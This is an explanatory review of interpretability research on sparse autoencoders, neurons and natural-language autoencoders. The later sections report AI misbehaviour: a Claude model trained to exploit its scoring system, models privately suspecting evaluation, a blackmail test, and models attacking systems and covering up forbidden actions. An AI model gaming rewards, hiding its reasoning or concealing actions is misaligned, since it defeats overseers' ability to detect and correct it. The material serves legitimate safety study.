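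The same idea would work for the dataset in which ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop. Shuffling the labels only among texts with the same final character would show how much a probe learns beyond punctuation.

### SAEs trained on untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied an untrained baseline to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version kept the trained token embeddings and randomised everything else, while the others randomised the embeddings too. A further control gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so that no information about the token carried over between occurrences.

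They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and tested the descriptions. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The smallest random models scored lower.

A random network can preserve the structure of its input. If the input is a sparse sum Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse strengths z along different directions. Real networks also have non-linear steps, but toy experiments suggested these steps do not destroy the structure and may even make it sparser. An SAE can therefore find a latent for a word in a network that has learned nothing about language.

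The random and trained networks did have different kinds of latents. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers". In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still matched their descriptions well. Averaging the scores hid this difference, so Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks. Gerasimov and colleagues also found a difference in agreement across seeds, with almost no stable latents in a random GPT-2.

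This study tested descriptions, not concept probes, but the same problem should affect any classification task that individual words can solve. An SAE probe's score on such a task is evidence of something the network learned only if the score is higher than one from a copy of the network with random weights.

### SAEs with random directions

Even in a trained network, a concept that is easy to read linearly is also partly readable from random directions. Suppose the average activation for headlines about protests is 20 units from the average for other headlines, and activations vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A dense probe would make almost no errors. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best one typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with the line between the averages. Along that direction, the averages are 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 units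 apart, and a threshold halfway between them classifies about 82% of the headlines correctly.

This would also work on new headlines, so testing on held-out data would not expose it. Control tasks would not either, because the direction does carry some information about protests. The remedy is to compare trained SAEs with random ones. When Chanin gave an SAE random weights and adjusted its threshold to keep the usual number of latents active, probes with five latents were 74.4% accurate, compared with 85.8% for the trained SAE. The random SAE therefore achieved about two-thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over the 50% expected from guessing.

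Korznikov and colleagues went further by training SAEs with some of their directions held at or near random values. They used three baselines:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the write directions stay random and the encoder learns.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the read directions stay random, while the thresholds and the write directions learn.
- In the soft-frozen version, the write directions start out random and can move until their cosine with the starting direction falls to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The encoder learns freely.

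In their summary, the baselines score close to fully trained SAEs: 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, 0.87 compared with 0.90 on written descriptions, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing. The editing test copies some latent values from Tokyo into a sentence about Paris. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The researchers train a mask to choose which latents to copy, so the test evaluates sets of latents rather than single ones.

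The probing and editing scores in the summary come from different baselines. These results are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance (%) | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

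No single baseline was close to the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder nearly matched it on probing with one latent but was much worse at editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched it on editing but was worse at probing, especially with five latents. On descriptions, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88, while only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. Guessing would score 0.5, because half of the passages in that test activated the latent.

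### How random is the soft-frozen baseline?

Only the soft-frozen version matched the trained SAE on editing, and its directions can still move substantially. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature almost certainly lies out of reach of every latent's starting direction. That makes an exact match very unlikely, but a latent can still partly match the feature. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction s is nearly perpendicular to any given feature f, yet the latent can move to 0.8s + 0.6f, which has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. As with steering, a partial match may be enough for a successful edit.

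A tighter limit is a stronger test. At a minimum cosine of 0.95, a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine of only 0.31 with it. The editing score then fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the score for probing with one latent fell from 0.66 to 0.64. These drops are small for such a strict limit, so Korznikov and colleagues are right that these scores do not require accurate write directions.

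They chose the soft-frozen design after noticing that, 5% of the way through training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance although most write directions had barely moved from their random starting points. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) also found that much of an SAE's advantage comes from its encoder. On a measure based on ablating latents, a trained dictionary scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one but only 1.19 times as high as a soft-frozen one. The smaller advantage also depended on how tightly the researchers froze the directions.

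### What the small gaps leave open

A small gap between the trained SAE and the baselines could mean that training adds little to the latents, or that the tests cannot detect what it adds. The editing results at layer 19 illustrate the second possibility. An edit that changed nothing would fail to move Paris to Japan but would preserve every other fact, for a score of about 0.5. The trained SAE scored 0.51 at that layer and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51, so they match mainly because none of them did much better than an edit that changed nothing.

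The gaps are also uncertain, because Korznikov and colleagues trained only three SAEs of each kind. The difference between 0.72 and 0.69 on probing was not statistically significant, but with so few runs, that is only weak evidence that the two are equal. Across both SAE designs and all the layers and models tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on editing. "Match", the word used in the paper's summary, is therefore too strong, although the gaps are smaller than we would expect if only a correct dictionary could score well.

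An average score can also hide individual latents that match the model's own variables. If a few hundred latents matched and the rest did not, a random sample of 200 would include very few of them. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a rejection of SAEs.

Comparing latents across training seeds would probably separate trained SAEs from the soft-frozen baseline more clearly. If two soft-frozen latents started in unrelated directions s₁ and s₂ and moved towards the same feature f, they would end up at about 0.8s₁ + 0.6f and 0.8s₂ + 0.6f. Their cosine similarity would be only 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Many latents in fully trained SAEs pass that threshold, which is hard to explain by a random starting direction with a limited correction.

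### When an SAE probe loses

True units can also score lower than a dense probe. Suppose a model has one variable for each of 40 European countries, an SAE has a perfect latent for each, and the task is to detect texts that mention a European country. If each positive text mentions one country and all 40 are equally common, a probe that uses 16 latents can detect at most 40% of them. Even with no false positives, its accuracy on balanced data is 70%. A dense probe can learn one read direction that responds to all 40 countries and score close to 100%. The SAE probe scores lower because the researchers chose the label "European country", and the model need not have a variable for it.

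There are several other possible reasons for a loss, and each has its own check.

| Possible reason | How to check |
|---|---|
| The SAE has no latent for the concept | Train a larger SAE, or use text with more examples, and see whether a suitable latent appears |
| The concept involves many latents | Let the probe use more latents and see whether it catches up |
| The reconstruction lost the information | Compare a dense probe on the reconstruction with one on the original activation |
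| The model does not share the label | Edit activations along the dense probe's direction and see whether the output changes consistently for everything the label covers |

More than one reason can apply, as may have happened in Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests.

A flaw in the benchmark can also cause a bad score. Chanin built an artificial SAE whose latents were exactly the true features and tested it on a benchmark for removing bias from a classifier. The benchmark trains a classifier on data in which two attributes, such as profession and gender, always occur together. It then removes the latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. The artificial SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and Chanin advises against using this benchmark.

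When a probe on SAE features loses to a dense probe, the result is therefore good evidence against using that SAE for that task, but weak evidence that the model has no true units. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the true units might give probes only a mild advantage. They suggest testing this on models trained to play board games, where the true features are known. If probes on those features also failed to beat dense probes, the losses on language models would be little reason to think that SAEs had found the wrong units.

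## Neurons and written descriptions as rival units

If SAE latents are the wrong units, groups of latents may be the right ones. In 2026, researchers also argued for two alternatives that don't use SAEs. One is the single neuron, which much of the field had set aside in favour of learned dictionaries. The other is a short description of each activation, written by a second language model.

### The argument that researchers misread superposition

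In his informal October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers misread the evidence that turned them away from neurons, some of which he helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads this combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with a similar structure. According to a news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he also now thinks that the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape they share.

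His new training runs are better evidence than either reinterpretation. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but he found that 99–100% were after he added later improvements to the architecture and kept the training data and model size the same. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. If networks that run short of neurons pack unrelated things together, more neurons in the smaller versions should have responded to unrelated things. The experiment therefore tests between the two theories, though only on one family of image models.

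Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron comes to respond to things close to what it already detects, and then to things close to those. One neuron for the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A neuron has two poles, its positive and negative activations. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job and 7% had two related jobs, while 2–4% were not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

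Recursive generalization is hard to refute in this form because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two topics, so someone looking for a link between a neuron's functions will usually find one. The idea would be more convincing if blinded raters could tell the functions of one neuron from functions taken from two different neurons.

### Tests on a modern language model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata is one of the five authors. A neuron in this model resembles an SAE latent, except that its vectors are part of the model. It has two read vectors, g and u, and a write vector w. For an input x, it adds

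SiLU(g · x) × (u · x) × w

to the residual stream. The function SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, the neuron's activation is about 5.7. If u · x is −2 instead, it is about −5.7, at the other pole. If g · x is −3, the activation is only about 0.3 in size.

Neurons meet some parts of the claim by construction. A neuron adds a multiple of the same vector in every context, the network itself computes the neuron's activation, and nobody has to train a second model to find it. It remains to be shown that each neuron represents a single thing and that people can describe it.

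The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run of the model, which raised the loss by 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Most of the model's performance evidently doesn't depend on weak activations, though a few tasks could depend on them without much effect on the average loss.

They then studied what each neuron does when it is strongly active. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. They grouped similar circuits into "modes", so two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

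AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. A model also predicted each neuron's activation token by token from its description. For strong activations, replacing a removed neuron's activations with the predicted values recovered 73% of the loss that the best possible substitute could recover. If removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best substitute could recover 0.08 of that, the predictions would recover about 0.058. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

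This last result is impressive because it required new examples, whereas random text is as easy a comparison for neurons as for latents. But none of these figures shows that neurons are special. A comparison with random directions, which Tigges and colleagues also used as baselines, could show this. If neurons are the right units, a random mixture of many neurons should have more modes than a single neuron and be harder to describe.

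### Objections to neurons as units

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. A neuron with two modes is not one indivisible unit, even if both modes are easy to describe. When the Colorado neuron is active, its value alone does not show whether the text concerns Colorado or a tornado, so later layers have to use a combination of neurons to distinguish the two. The curves and surfaces that some models use for dates and character counts also involve several directions. Cammarata himself says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

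The results may also depend on the texts used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text is not enough. The post proposes that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. It suggests repeating the tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense, tokens known to make models behave strangely, and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. On such texts, strong activations might belong to different circuits, and a mode that is rare in ordinary text might become common. SAEs have the same weakness, and their dictionaries also depend on the text used to train them, whereas a model's neurons are the same whatever text researchers examine.

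Other researchers object to the wider conclusions people drew from the essay. According to the same news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Describing neurons one at a time might not raise that figure much, because a model's behaviour depends on how very many neurons interact.

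### What clean neurons would mean for SAEs

If most neurons have one describable job, the original reason for training SAEs on neurons largely disappears. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 512 neurons because the neurons seemed uninterpretable. A latent that combines several neurons with describable jobs would be further from the model's own variables than the neurons are. Hu and colleagues found that neurons had high fidelity but low stability, but this would not weaken the case for neurons. Their measurements tested whether sparse decompositions would be unique, and the network's weights already determine which neurons there are.

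The consequences are smaller for SAEs trained on the residual stream, as most recent ones are. A model with 30 layers of 16,000 neurons has 480,000 write vectors. If its residual stream has 4,000 dimensions, those vectors cannot all be at right angles, so there is superposition in the stream even if every neuron has exactly one function. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) makes a similar point about weights. Even a perfect set of features would have to interact through the narrow residual stream. Two features that never occur together can then appear strongly connected, which makes the circuits hard to read from the weights. The paper also continues to treat individual neurons as polysemantic.

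The neurons' write vectors could already be treated as a dictionary for the stream, with their activations as the strengths. Halfway through the example model, 240,000 neurons have written to the stream. If 7.8% of their activations matter, as in the Qwen experiment, the list for one token has about 18,700 entries, plus the contributions of the attention heads and the token embedding. An SAE usually needs 20 to 200 latents per token, so it could still be a useful summary of the stream, but its brevity is not evidence that the network itself uses that summary.

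The argument also confuses showing that superposition was the wrong explanation for a messy neuron with showing that the neuron is the right unit. Besides the case from Bricken and colleagues, the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes another way for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition, in which a network stores features at right angles to one another but not along its neurons. With two neurons and the features (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. The tests on Qwen bear more directly on whether neurons are the right unit than the history of InceptionV1 does.

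### Turning activations into text and back

The second rival replaces a fixed list of items with written descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models at Anthropic to turn an activation into ordinary text and back. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only these paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original activation. As with an SAE, the aim is a small squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction.

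Both models start as copies of the model under study, and training has two stages:

1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads text snippets and writes down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually explains 30–40% of the variance.
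2. The verbalizer writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that lead to accurate reconstructions. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. Meanwhile, the reconstructor continues to learn from the new descriptions. This raises the explained variance to 60–80%.

The first stage is essential because some early runs without it produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The objective alone therefore does not ensure that descriptions are readable, let alone true.

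### How the researchers checked the descriptions

A verbalizer and reconstructor could learn a secret code, such as one that encodes numbers in word order. To test for one, the team paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled the order of their points. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also steered the model by editing descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the "grab it" couplet described earlier with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the scaled difference to the real activation. This worked about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on this model. In a second experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty"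 in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model more often gave the odd number the user had asked for. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed something the model used to choose its answer.

Researchers also checked whether the descriptions show when the model suspects that it is being tested. The descriptions mentioned this suspicion more often in safety and ability tests than in real use, and changed in the expected direction when researchers steered the model towards or away from it. In ten of 16 evaluations, the suspicion appeared in descriptions for more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced it. But in a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the descriptions omitted suspicions that the model had written down, even at neighbouring tokens.

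The clearest comparison with SAEs comes from an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers. The training used invented documents about an Oxford study of those flaws. An AI agent with access to the verbalizer's descriptions could discover that the model was exploiting these supposed flaws without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help the agent do this, because their latents revealed single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea behind them. However, the verbalizer had an advantage because it started as a copy of the altered model and so already contained knowledge of the invented study.

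### Why a good description can still be false

That advantage also raises the main doubt about the method. The verbalizer is a whole language model, so it can infer things that the activation does not contain or add things it has memorized. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this the most worrying possibility. An SAE's encoder is far less able to add such content, since it only takes dot products and applies a threshold.

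The descriptions contain some invented claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though reconstruction improved.

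A false sentence can even help reconstruction. Suppose an activation represents France, and the verbalizer writes that the text mentions Paris when it does not. The reconstructor might turn "Paris" into a vector mostly along the France direction, and the pair would earn a high reward for a false statement. Paraphrasing or translating the sentence would not expose the error, because the new version would still mention Paris. The team's deletion test is consistent with this. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction most on average, but removing false claims related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated ones.

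Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself. They cannot check a claim that the model "suspects a test" this way, which is why the experiments on steering and more realistic prompts matter. The reconstruction also misses 20–40% of the variance, which could contain something the model relies on but cannot express in words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor.

Even a perfectly accurate description would not identify units of representation. The verbalizer writes a new paragraph each time, and the word "rabbit" has no fixed direction or strength. Its effect on the reconstruction can depend on every other word in the paragraph. So there is no dictionary of units to test for uniqueness or match across training runs. Two paragraphs can correctly describe the same activation but divide it up differently. The method competes with SAEs as a way of finding out what a model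 is representing, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no insight into the geometry of representations or the algorithms a model uses.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced several of the founding SAE studies, has since changed its priorities. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction. The safety work mainly aims to detect misalignment that a model does not put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes.

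Much of the argument is about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning reveals less. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". A team could accept all of this and still believe that networks have units that SAEs partly recover. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's team, had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

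These decisions are evidence of which methods two leading groups expect to produce results soon, and they make it less likely that either group will soon settle the question of units. But Anthropic has not abandoned SAEs. In June, a note from its fellows programme in *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a new version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. The study of written descriptions also used SAE features to check one of its findings, about why Claude Opus 4.6 had ignored the result of a calculation tool.
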